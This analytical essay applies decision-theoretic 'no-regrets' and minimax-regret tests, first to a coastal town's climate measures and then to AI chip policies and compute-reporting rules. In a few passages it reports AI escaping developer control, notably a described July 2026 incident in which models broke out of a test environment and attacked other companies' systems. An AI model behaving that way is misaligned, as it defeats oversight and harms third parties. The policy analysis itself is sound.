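A measure is insurance if NB(a, s₀) is negative but its net benefit is positive in at least one harmful scenario. Its premium is −NB(a, s₀), which is £1 million for the culvert and £50 million for the wall.

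The culvert is therefore both insurance and low-regrets in the low-cost sense. But a buyer can lose more than the premium. The wall also loses £10 million under moderate change, and whether it is worth building depends on how likely severe change is.

### Regret as Leonard Savage defined it

In decision theory, "regret" has a technical meaning that can lead to a very different choice. The American statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, compares what a person gets from a decision with the most they could have got if they had known the true state of the world beforehand. Savage calls the difference "loss". Others had proposed "regret", but Savage thought the word too emotional and likely to suggest that people always find out what they missed. Later writers use it anyway. In the notation above, the regret of measure a in scenario s is

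R(a, s) = (the highest net benefit of any option in s) − NB(a, s)

Suppose the council can choose only one option. The most it can gain is £2 million if the climate does not change, £4 million under moderate change and £200 million under severe change. Subtracting each option's net benefit from those figures gives its regret:

| | No climate change | Moderate change | Severe change | Largest regret |
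|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak repair | 0 | 0 | 194 | 194 |
| Larger culvert | 3 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
| Sea wall | 52 | 14 | 0 | 52 |
| Doing nothing | 2 | 4 | 200 | 200 |

The no-regrets test compares a measure with doing nothing, while Savage's regret compares it with the best option available. This is why leak repair can be a no-regrets policy and still have a regret of up to £194 million, almost as much as the regret from doing nothing. If the council repaired the pipes and the sea then flooded the town, it would be £6 million better off than if it had done nothing and £194 million worse off than if it had built the wall.

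Savage's minimax rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the sea wall, the option that fails the no-regrets test most badly. (Savage also allows people to choose by lot between options, a possibility that the example leaves out.)

DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the minimax-regret rule to global emissions. They paired each of six climate models with each of seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, and treated each of the 42 pairs as possibly correct. For each pair, they calculated the path of emission cuts that minimised the combined cost of the cuts and the climate damage. They added a policy of making no cuts, calculated the regret of all 43 policies under every pair, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

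The result favoured a fairly low discount rate of 2%. For most of the weights used to balance costs against damages, it kept warming below 2°C above the 1900–10 level. The calculation is limited because it assumes that a planner chooses a path at the start and never revises it. But it shows that an analyst can justify large emission cuts without estimating the probability of severe warming or requiring every measure to pay for itself.

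The minimax rule also ignores probabilities, so the council would build the wall even if everyone in town thought severe change had a one-in-a-million chance. Savage gives the example of an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. A person following the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to take it, although betting against obsolescence looked very sound. Savage therefore treats the rule as a rough guide, acceptable when the largest regret is small compared with what other serious options could lose, leaving aside scenarios that are almost incredible. £52 million is much less than £194 million, but the town might still be unable to afford it.

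Herman Chernoff, another statistician, objected that a new option can change the ranking of the old ones. Savage compares this to a shopper who buys a duck instead of a chicken after hearing that the butcher also has geese. Suppose the wall is unavailable. The culvert's largest regret is then £3 million and leak repair's is £14 million, so the council lays the culvert. Now a developer proposes shops beside the stream. They would gain £15 million if the climate did not change, break even under moderate change and lose £20 million under severe change. The shops' largest regret is £40 million, so the council rejects them. But their possible £15 million gain raises the culvert's largest regret to £16 million, while leak repair's stays at £14 million. The council therefore switches to leak repair, even though it will not build the shops.

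The no-regrets test avoids this problem because it compares each measure only with the baseline. But another of Savage's examples counts against using it as the only basis for decisions. A man suspects that his ladder is defective. A new one costs him 1 unit. Using the old one gains him 1 if it is sound and loses him 10 if it breaks. If he considers only the worst possible outcome, he throws the old ladder away even after a series of free tests has shown it to be sound. In the same way, a government that accepts only no-regrets measures will reject the wall however strongly the evidence points to severe change, as long as the harmless scenario remains on its list.

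Savage also adapts the minimax rule to groups whose members disagree about probabilities. Each member estimates how much worse each proposal is than the one they think best, and the group adopts the proposal whose largest estimate is smallest. If that largest estimate is low, nobody will think the group is making a serious mistake. Savage calls the method flagrantly undemocratic because an opinion has the same influence whether one person or a hundred hold it. He adds that members might lie about their beliefs to influence the result. A requirement that every policy be no-regrets has the same defects. One councillor who was certain that the climate will not change, or pretended to be, could block the wall.

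### Choosing more than one measure

If the council can adopt several measures at once, it no longer has to choose between repairing pipes and protecting the town from the sea. This assumes, for simplicity, that it can afford all the measures and that their net benefits add together. Leak repair then improves any package by £2 million, £4 million or £6 million, depending on the scenario, so the council should include it whatever it decides about the wall.

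Leak repair alone now has an even larger regret. Under severe change, it gains £220 million less than the best package, which contains all three measures and gains £226 million. Leak repair plus the wall has the smallest maximum regret, at £50 million. Adding the culvert raises this to £51 million because the culvert loses £1 million if the climate does not change. A council following the minimax rule would therefore leave out the culvert, giving up £20 million under severe change to avoid losing £1 million under no change, which is another reason to treat the rule as a rough guide.

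Packages also make the no-regrets test easier to abuse, because an advocate could get an unprofitable measure through by pairing it with a profitable one. Leak repair and the culvert together gain £1 million, £7 million and £26 million, so the package passes although the culvert alone fails. To prevent this, the council should test what each measure adds to the rest of the package.

The net benefits of different measures often can't be added together. If the wall and the culvert would protect some of the same basements, the council would count that benefit twice by adding their figures. Some measures also increase the value of others. A flood warning, for example, is worth more when there is a safe road out of town. In such cases, analysts have to calculate the net benefit of each combination of measures separately.

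### Where the test breaks

"Every scenario" means every scenario on the analyst's list. If the council left out the future without climate change, the culvert would pass. Leak repair could fail if the council added a future in which the town's main employer closed and demand for water halved, since the water it saved would be worth much less. Adding futures never makes the test easier to pass, so advocates benefit from a short list. Opponents benefit from a long one, because almost any policy loses money in some bizarre future. Both sides therefore need to agree on which futures are plausible before they see the results.

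The list may also need to cover disagreements about values. DeCanio and colleagues include a range of discount rates partly because the right rate depends on how much weight the present generation should give to later ones, and testing a policy at only one rate assumes an answer to that question. The economist William Nordhaus discounted the welfare of later generations at 3% a year and favoured slow, modest emission cuts. Nicholas Stern used 0.1% and favoured fast, deep ones.

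Costs are easy to miss. The IPCC found that most studies using the no-regrets idea had left out some external or implementation costs, and Michigan's weatherization trial showed how wrong such forecasts can be. A missed cost is most likely to change the result for a measure that passes narrowly. If the council's engineers had forgotten £3 million for traffic control and resurfacing, leak repair would yield −1, 1 and 3 instead of 2, 4 and 6, and nothing on the council's list would pass.

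A policy can look better than it is if the baseline assumes too much waste. In economists' terms, an efficient economy produces as much as it can for a given level of emissions, so cutting emissions always means giving something up. In a wasteful economy, a good policy can both cut emissions and raise output. According to the IPCC, engineering studies of particular industries have mostly assumed waste, while studies that model the whole economy have assumed efficiency. If analysts assume efficiency and leave out the climate benefit, no emissions policy can be no-regrets.

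Anyone who calls a policy no-regrets should therefore be able to name the failure it corrects, such as landlords' weak incentive to insulate rented homes. They also need to show that the benefit of correcting the failure exceeds the policy's cost, which is not guaranteed even when the failure is real. If people were about to solve the problem themselves, only the benefit of solving it sooner counts.

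The test adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. Suppose leak repair's £2 million net benefit without climate change consists of a £5 million gain to the water company and a £3 million loss to households through higher bills. The company could repay the households and still come out ahead, but the measure passes whether or not it does. The households might reasonably regret the policy. A stricter test would require every group to break even in every scenario, but very few public policies could meet it.

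Adding up costs and benefits also requires a common unit. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes a serious dispute within the IPCC over its economists' attempt to express the damage from climate change in money for the 1995 assessment. The dispute centred on equity, particularly how to value lives in countries with very different levels of wealth. It persuaded governments and the assessment's writers that nobody could yet produce an objective global cost-benefit analysis. Whether a policy has a net benefit can depend on whose losses the analyst counts and the monetary value assigned to them.

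Finally, a measure can pass the test and still be a poor use of money. Suppose leak repair costs £10 million and returns £12 million if the climate does not change, a gain of £2 million. A flood warning system that cost the same and returned twice its cost, the low end of the published estimates, would gain £10 million. If the council can afford only one, repairing the leaks means giving up £8 million. Officials' time and public patience are also limited, so a council that uses them on a marginal measure may have little left for a better one.

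Savage's regret measures this last problem. The IPCC noted in 2001 that a broader definition of "no-regrets" could also require that a policy not rule out an outcome that would look even better in hindsight, but that research on cutting emissions had not taken up the idea. Under that definition, leak repair would not count as no-regrets if it used up the money for the wall and severe climate change followed.

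Savage's regret also avoids the problem of a flattering baseline. Changing the baseline raises or lowers the result of every option in a given scenario by the same amount, so the gaps between options don't change. But Savage's method needs a full list of alternatives, and an analyst can make a policy's regret look small by leaving out a better one.

### Searching for the futures where a policy fails

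An analyst who considers only a few scenarios can easily miss a future in which a policy does badly. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making to look for such futures systematically. It is one of the methods behind the IPCC's move towards robust policies. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes) illustrates the method with sustainable development. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it where the future is too uncertain for analysis based on prediction alone.

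The analyst starts with a proposed policy and a computer model of its effects. For the town's sea wall, the uncertain inputs might include sea-level rise, storm strength, construction costs and the number of houses behind the wall. The analyst runs the model thousands of times with different combinations of inputs and records whether the wall meets the council's goals in each run. The analyst then uses a statistical procedure called scenario discovery to find the few inputs that best separate the successes from the failures.

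Suppose the search shows that the wall nearly always loses money when the sea rises by less than 40 centimetres, and also does badly when construction costs double. The council now knows which uncertainties matter most and can change the plan to deal with them. It might repair the leaks and reserve land for the wall now, then build it only if tide gauges show the sea rising faster than a set rate. The analyst would run the new plan through the same futures to see which failures remained.

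The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams and water supplies in the American West, used the method with seven states to find ways to make the Colorado River basin less vulnerable to shortages. Costa Rica used it to evaluate its national climate pledge. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* explains that analysts using such methods generally leave probabilities until decision-makers are ready to choose. People who disagree about how likely a future is can still agree on whether a plan would fail in it.

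The IPCC's latest assessment lists low-regrets measures among the ways to manage deep uncertainty, along with keeping options open and planning in stages. These measures often come first in a plan, while officials watch for signs that the later parts are necessary.

But the results depend on the quality of the model. If the modellers left out the levee effect, thousands of runs would not show that the wall had attracted new houses to the land behind it. The method also sets no fixed threshold for passing, so the council has to decide how many failures it will accept and how bad they may be. Most of the council might easily choose a plan that loses a little in a few unlikely futures and gains heavily in all the others. That plan would still fail the no-regrets test, and a resident who expected one of those unlikely futures would still have a reason to vote against it.

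## Applying the test to AI policy: scenarios, baselines and whose benefits count

Writers on AI policy have borrowed the terms "no-regret" and "low-regret" from climate planners, but they rarely do the calculations behind them. They often don't specify in which future scenarios a measure must be worthwhile, what would happen without it, or whose benefits count.

### The 23 recommendations

The most developed example is the Institute for Progress report led by Tim Fist and Saif Khan. It concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of designing and training better ones. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that this work could be fully automated by 2028. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing it would do more good than harm, so they looked for preparations that a government would be unlikely to regret. They say a measure should:

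- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

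They believe 23 measures across seven areas meet these conditions. The table gives one measure from each area. The last column is inferred from the measures and is not the institute's own estimate.

| Area | One of the measures | Likely benefit if the danger never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI companies publish how much of their research AI does | Better public understanding of AI |
| Government capacity | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | Expertise on other AI risks |
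| Risk management | Guidelines for a sudden jump in AI abilities | Little |
| Verification | A data centre whose use of chips outsiders can check | Little, unless governments want to limit some other use of AI |
| Resilience | Stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats | Fewer successful attacks and outbreaks |
| Competition with China | Enough electricity for American data centres | Power for ordinary AI services |
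| Diplomacy | US and Chinese officials draft joint guidelines | A working channel between the two governments |

Such different measures can all qualify because the third condition can be met in either of two ways. A prize competition for verification technology, funded by philanthropists, qualifies because it costs the government little. A large investment in electricity qualifies because people will use the power anyway. The condition therefore combines the no-regrets test with the low-cost sense of "low-regrets", but it doesn't specify how low the cost must be.

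It also doesn't require the "clear benefits" to exceed the costs. In its executive summary, the Institute for Progress asks only that a measure have some "upside" if the risks prove unlikely. A programme that cost $100 million and returned $10 million would have some upside but lose $90 million. The institute argues that a stronger CAISI would help the government understand and reduce a variety of AI risks even if AI research were never fully automated. That is the right kind of argument for a no-regrets measure, but someone would still have to show that the help is worth $84 million a year.

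The institute's harmless future also differs from one in which alignment is easy. Even if AI systems took over AI research and did exactly what their makers intended, some of the risks that worry the institute would remain. A measure can therefore meet the institute's third condition without being worthwhile in a future where alignment is easy.

### Strategists and sceptics

Other writers use similar words for different tests. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps" that could serve as the foundations of a full strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.) This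 aim is closer to robustness than to no regrets, since a country might accept a steady loss to avoid a disaster.

Winter and Bullock defend their plan to build up government capacity by arguing that it would barely slow innovation, and Bullock (2026) repeats the claim. But a policy that doesn't slow innovation can still waste public money. Winter and Bullock concede that most of their proposals would be redundant if AI progress levelled off, but argue that a 5% chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better would justify spending that had a 95% chance of being wasted. This is an argument for insurance, and it works only for readers who accept something like the 5% figure.

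Some people who doubt that AI will soon transform the world have also endorsed a list of measures. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of a separate, superintelligent species. In late 2025, the pair wrote a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk and lists policies that both sides support, including independent audits, disclosure of safety measures and more technical expertise in government. They consider many actions "sensible in any possible future world", and expect transparency to be useful even if AI never speeds up its own development.

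Agreement between such opponents is good evidence that a policy doesn't depend on one forecast, but weaker evidence that its benefits exceed its costs, since the essay doesn't compare them. The group also included no one who thought alignment was easy. Both camps consider it unsolved, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that other safeguards will keep AI under control.

Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a July workshop that took the same approach to economic policy. The 46 participants, from AI companies, unions and other organisations, mapped two futures and looked for actions worth taking in either. One idea that won support was to use taxes and government purchasing to share the wealth from AI. Such a policy mainly moves money from some people to others, so whether it has a net benefit depends heavily on how an analyst values each group's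 gains.

### Leaving out the benefit of preventing misalignment

Just as the IPCC left out the climate benefit of emission cuts, an analyst of chip policies should leave out the benefit of averting harm by misaligned AI. Call that benefit M(a, s) and all other benefits K(a, s). The net benefit of policy a in scenario s is then

NB(a, s) = M(a, s) + K(a, s) − C(a, s)

and the policy has to pay for itself through K alone.

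Many dangers still count. The Institute for Progress describes three: AI that helps people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks faster than others can build defences, AI that escapes its developer's control, and AI that gives one company too much power. Only the loss of control is a failure of alignment. A perfectly obedient model can still obey a criminal who has stolen it or a chief executive who wants to crush competitors. If a chip policy makes either kind of misuse less likely, the gain belongs in K.

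The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems, is harder to classify. Because the harm has already happened, an adaptation planner would count the benefit of preventing a repeat, as UKCIP counted protection against the floods Britain already had. But someone who expects alignment to be easy also expects developers to eliminate such incidents. A policy that is justified only if they recur will not persuade that person, so the stricter course is to leave out the benefit of preventing them.

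No such exclusion applies to costs. If a chip policy delays a medical discovery by a year, the patients' loss counts in full. That loss may be largest when alignment is easy, because more capable AI would then bring its benefits with less danger.

### Eight futures

Alignment difficulty alone does not determine what a chip policy is worth. Relations between the United States and China matter too, because a military rival's computing power is a threat in a way that a trading partner's is not. Combining the two gives four futures:

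| | Calm US–China relations | Hostile US–China relations |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy | Chip policies must pay through ordinary uses, such as catching criminals | Denying or watching a rival's chips may bring military benefits, but retaliation may be costly |
| Alignment hard | An agreement to slow down is possible, and both sides need ways to check it | A slowdown is harder to agree, and a lead may buy time for safety research |

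Each of the four then divides according to whether compute remains a bottleneck, that is, whether the most capable models still need so many chips that only a few organisations can train them. If it does, a list of large data centres covers most of the places that could train such a model. If better algorithms let a small company train one on a few hundred chips, the list misses many of them. The government and the companies would still pay to maintain it, so a policy is most likely to fail the no-regrets test where compute has stopped being a bottleneck.

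China might also learn to make enough advanced chips of its own. Compute could then remain scarce worldwide while the United States lost much of its influence over who has it. An export control would lose value, but a reporting rule for American data centres might not, so analysts need to consider this possibility separately for each policy.

To count as no-regrets, a policy must at least break even in all four futures where alignment is easy. The four where alignment is hard also need checking, because the policy could make misalignment more dangerous, for example by frightening a rival into cutting safety tests. A policy that passes only when relations are hostile is no-regrets only for people who are sure of that hostility.

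In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) also use three yes-or-no questions to produce eight "worlds": whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier. These questions suit a study of how the United States can keep its lead, which is the subject of the essay by Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Feldman. They do not separate futures in which powerful AI is easy to control from those in which it isn't. According to the essay, a few priorities, including access to compute and energy, should hold across most of the eight worlds, but a no-regrets policy would have to hold in all of them.

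### The rules already in force

The rules already in force and no rules at all are both sensible baselines for chip policies, but a new proposal should be compared with the rules in force. California and New York, for example, already require the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing severe risks. If Congress passed a similar law, its benefit would be only what it added to the state laws. According to the Institute for Progress, neither state's law would have made OpenAI disclose the July break-out, so a federal law could still add something.

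The second baseline, having no rules, is for judging whether an existing policy was worth adopting. Under this baseline, the costs of the US export controls include every sale that American companies have lost because of them since 2022. Those losses don't count when deciding whether to tighten the controls next year. Repealing the controls would not fully undo their effects, because any Chinese chip factories built in response would remain.

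The rules assumed in a baseline can also change. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report regularly, but officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. A baseline that assumes today's rules will last for ten years may therefore be a poor forecast.

Advocates can also make a policy look better by assuming that something terrible will happen without it. The Institute for Progress warns that an unprepared government might respond to a crisis with a draconian measure, such as a ban on AI data centres. To count avoiding such a ban as a benefit of preparation, an analyst would have to estimate how likely the ban is and how much preparation lowers the chance. If misaligned AI caused the crisis, the test would exclude this benefit anyway.

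### A gain for one country and a loss for the world

In climate policy, the side benefits that determine whether an emission cut is no-regrets, such as cleaner local air, rarely harm other countries. But the main purpose of some chip policies is to leave a rival worse off.

Suppose a US rule denies Chinese companies chips that would have earned them $6 billion a year. American chipmakers lose $2 billion in profit, and the US government values the resulting military advantage at $5 billion. The United States gains $3 billion, so the rule passes the test. If China's $6 billion loss also counts, the two countries together lose $3 billion. If China's weaker military position is as bad for China as it is good for the United States, the combined loss rises to $8 billion.

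A military advantage can benefit both sides if it deters a war that would have badly hurt both. It can also make war more likely if the weaker country decides to fight before it falls further behind. So whether a rule of this kind passes the test for the world as a whole depends largely on its effect on the risk of war, which is very hard to estimate.

Many American proposals count benefits to the United States first. Sullivan and Feldman include a greater American advantage over China in their definition of success. Fist and colleagues want to extend the US lead over China in AI, partly to gain time to manage the risks and partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A Chinese official would probably not consider a policy with that goal low-regret. Counting only effects on the United States also leaves out losses to friendly countries, such as lost sales at the Dutch machine maker ASML.

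American officials answer to American voters and have reason to put them first. But a policy meant to prepare for an agreement with China will eventually need China's consent, and Chinese officials will weigh the costs and benefits for themselves. Analysts should therefore report national and global results separately. A policy that passes the test for each country on its own is especially useful, because both governments could accept it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

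### Where the climate analogy strains

Governments and companies may try to defeat a chip rule. Climate adaptation rarely faces this problem, since the weather does not respond to a sea wall, and people who build houses behind the wall are not trying to defeat it. Marsh argues in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that export controls on chips encourage smuggling, which would make a later agreement harder to check, and encourage China to build its own supply, which would make the controls less effective.

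A policy can also change which scenario occurs. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that American decisions may influence how easily rivals catch up and whether China races. If an export control turns calm relations hostile, an analyst who tests it under "hostile relations" may credit it with protecting the country from a danger it helped create.

One solution is to define each future by how the two governments are disposed to behave before the policy begins, and to count their reactions to the policy among its effects. Suppose a rule would gain the United States $3 billion a year if China ignored it, but China would respond with trade restrictions that cost the United States $5 billion a year. The rule then loses $2 billion a year in the calm future.

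Analysts may not know how a rival will respond. Marsh points out that a stronger American position could push a reluctant China towards an agreement. It could also make racing look safe enough that Washington no longer wants an agreement.

AI policy also lacks an agreed set of future scenarios. Climate researchers share a set called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe different courses for population, economic growth and technology. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) cites a study that used them to choose the agricultural research investments with the smallest maximum regret. Anyone who doubts such a result can test another policy against the same scenarios.

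Each organisation tends to write its own scenarios for AI, so a policy that passes the no-regrets test on one organisation's list may fail on another's. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. RAND has published eight that depend partly on whether a few organisations or many develop AGI. A later RAND report, summarised in Think Tank Weekly's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, traces expert disagreement to three questions: whether present methods are enough, how fast AI will spread, and how suddenly it will improve. The experts still disagree when they have the same information.

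Advances in the technology can also quickly make the figures outdated. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the bill's threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months of its passage, and that replacing it would have required a new law.

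Forecasts go out of date just as fast. In a joint essay, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams expected that AI systems would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on their own in early 2029. By August 2026, Fist and colleagues described impressive AI breakthroughs in mathematics as a regular event.

A verdict on a chip policy therefore needs a date and a plan for review. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), which draws partly on climate policy, recommends rules that governments can introduce early and adjust quickly. But Winter and Bullock warn that regulations tend to outlast the conditions they were written for. An analyst should count a rule's costs for as long as it is likely to stay in force, which may be long after it stops being useful.

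### A list without probabilities

The usual objection to testing AI policies this way is that nobody can say how likely each future is. Estimates do differ widely. Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with the warning and gave a personal estimate of more than 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such an outcome.

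But the no-regrets test needs only a list of futures. Climate researchers already work this way. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles 100 model structures from published research and ranks policies by their largest regret across them. Its method averages over uncertain quantities within each model, but doesn't require deciding how likely each model is to be right. Hubinger and Kapoor could similarly examine a chip policy in all eight futures without deciding which to expect.

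*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for a similar reason. When people have to agree on one set of assumptions before they act, they may never act. If they do agree and the assumptions prove wrong, the plan fails.

This answers the objection about probabilities, but the two sides would still have to agree on the list of futures and on the policy's net benefit in each one. In Michigan, researchers could compare forecasts of energy savings with families' actual bills. Few measurements of that quality exist for chip policies, and Marsh could not decide whether export controls on chips do more good than harm. When the evidence supports only a range for the net benefit, an analyst should call a policy no-regrets only if the low end of that range is at least zero in every listed future.

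## Does compute reporting pass?

Compute reporting is less of a burden on companies than chip tracking or export controls. It doesn't block sales or training runs, so the direct burden is mostly staff time spent on filings. Its benefits are harder to establish because they depend on officials doing something useful with the reports.

### From a threshold to a filing

The United States drew up a detailed reporting system but never put it fully into effect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that trained the most capable models or held the largest computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, sent AI developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. That September, it published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required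 regular reports.

The draft rule applied to any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication) and to any cluster of networked chips with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that limit would complete a 10²⁶-operation run in about twelve days at top speed. Chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data, so a more realistic estimate is 40% of top speed, or about a month. A leading chip of the time could do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the limit was equivalent to about 100,000 chips, half as many as Colossus had in March 2025.

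A company above either limit, or planning to cross it within six months, would email BIS every quarter. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover the company's training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the company protected them from theft, and how the model had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. The 2023 order also called for the location and total computing power of each large cluster. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop filing.

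AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as unfinished that November. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rule.

### The rules in force and the bills in Congress

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that a model will reach it. The law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" unless the developer shows otherwise. As LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) explains, the developer must then report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

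California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The largest developers also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

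Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would create federal duties. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the 10²⁶ limit and adds duties for companies above certain levels of revenue and spending. Its lead sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had earlier released a broader draft, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department decide which models to cover, using "capability or other thresholds."

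Neither bill had advanced far by the autumn. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 25 June and referred to a House committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the other was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

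| Rule | Who has to report | Main filings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 | Anyone with a training run above 10²⁶ operations or a cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second | Quarterly notice, then answers to questions | Never finalised |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Notice within two weeks; serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Incidents; quarterly risk summaries from the largest | In force |
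| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Incidents within 72 hours | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Incidents within 72 hours; registration and quarterly risk summaries from the largest | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Incidents and dangerous abilities within seven days | Introduced June 2026 |

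Since 2024, American lawmakers have moved away from requiring reports on compute itself. Most of the newer rules use the number of operations only to determine which companies must report, and those companies report mainly risks and incidents. Officials can use a list of training runs and clusters to see who could build a powerful model, and incident reports to learn that something has gone wrong with one.

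### What the filings would cost

BIS estimated that the companies affected by its 2024 proposal would together spend 5,000 hours a year complying with it. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. Split among 15 companies, 5,000 hours is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. At $200 an hour, a generous average for lawyers and engineers, the whole industry would pay $1 million a year.

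A training run at the limit of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours if the chips run at 40% of top speed. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A year of filings from every affected company would therefore cost less than 1% as much as one such run.

BIS, the agency proposing the rule, forecast the 5,000 hours, and because the rule never took effect, the forecast could not be checked against real filings. Such forecasts can be far too optimistic, as Michigan's weatherization programme showed. But even if BIS underestimated the burden by a factor of ten, the industry would pay only $10 million a year.

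The government would also have to pay people to read the filings. Ten officials at $200,000 each, including overheads, would add $2 million. Using BIS's estimate of the hours companies would spend on reporting, the total cost would be $3 million a year.

The FRONTIER Act would be more expensive because it requires much more than filings. A company that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would have to hire an outside auditor every year. One that spent at least $10 billion over the same period, with revenue above $5 billion, would also need a licensed verification organisation to examine its precautions and report at least every six months. If these checks cost $20 million a year for a company just above the higher limits, that would be about 0.6% of its annual spending on AI development.

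The company could easily afford it, but the audits need a separate test, as the culvert did in the coastal town. Otherwise the low cost of a quarterly email could make a much larger programme look cheap.

### What reporting is good for if alignment is easy

BIS based its proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can supply the military. Most of the agency's stated reasons therefore had little to do with losing control of AI. According to the Federal Register, officials needed to know how many companies could build advanced models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment, and whether enemies could use them to develop weapons. Much of this information would matter even if every model did what its makers intended.

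BIS already surveys other industries for the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, so there is some demand for such information. But the military can ask its own suppliers for it before buying from them. The extra benefit of a reporting rule comes mainly from information about companies that don't sell to the military and about plans that companies haven't made public.

Reporting could also help officials respond to theft and misuse. The FRONTIER Act would require each large developer to register three contacts and, if it is privately held, every owner with a stake of 5% or more. If criminals were using a stolen model, officials would know whom to call. The bill would also require developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if no one has been hurt. An early report could give officials time to warn likely targets before the thief used the model against them.

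California's existing law, SB 53, would do much less in such a case. As LawAI points out, it requires a developer to report the theft of its model's weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so a foreign government could steal a leading model without triggering a report. The state also cannot pass incident reports to other developers exposed to the same weakness. Amending the law to cover thefts as soon as they happen would therefore add a benefit even if alignment is easy.

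Grid planning is a weaker argument for compute reporting. A data centre's owner has to apply for a grid connection, so the utility learns about the project anyway. Planners also need to know how many megawatts the data centre will draw and when, which they cannot calculate directly from its operations per second. Since 2024 the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, whether or not they run AI. That kind of rule is more useful to energy planners than one aimed at the largest AI clusters.

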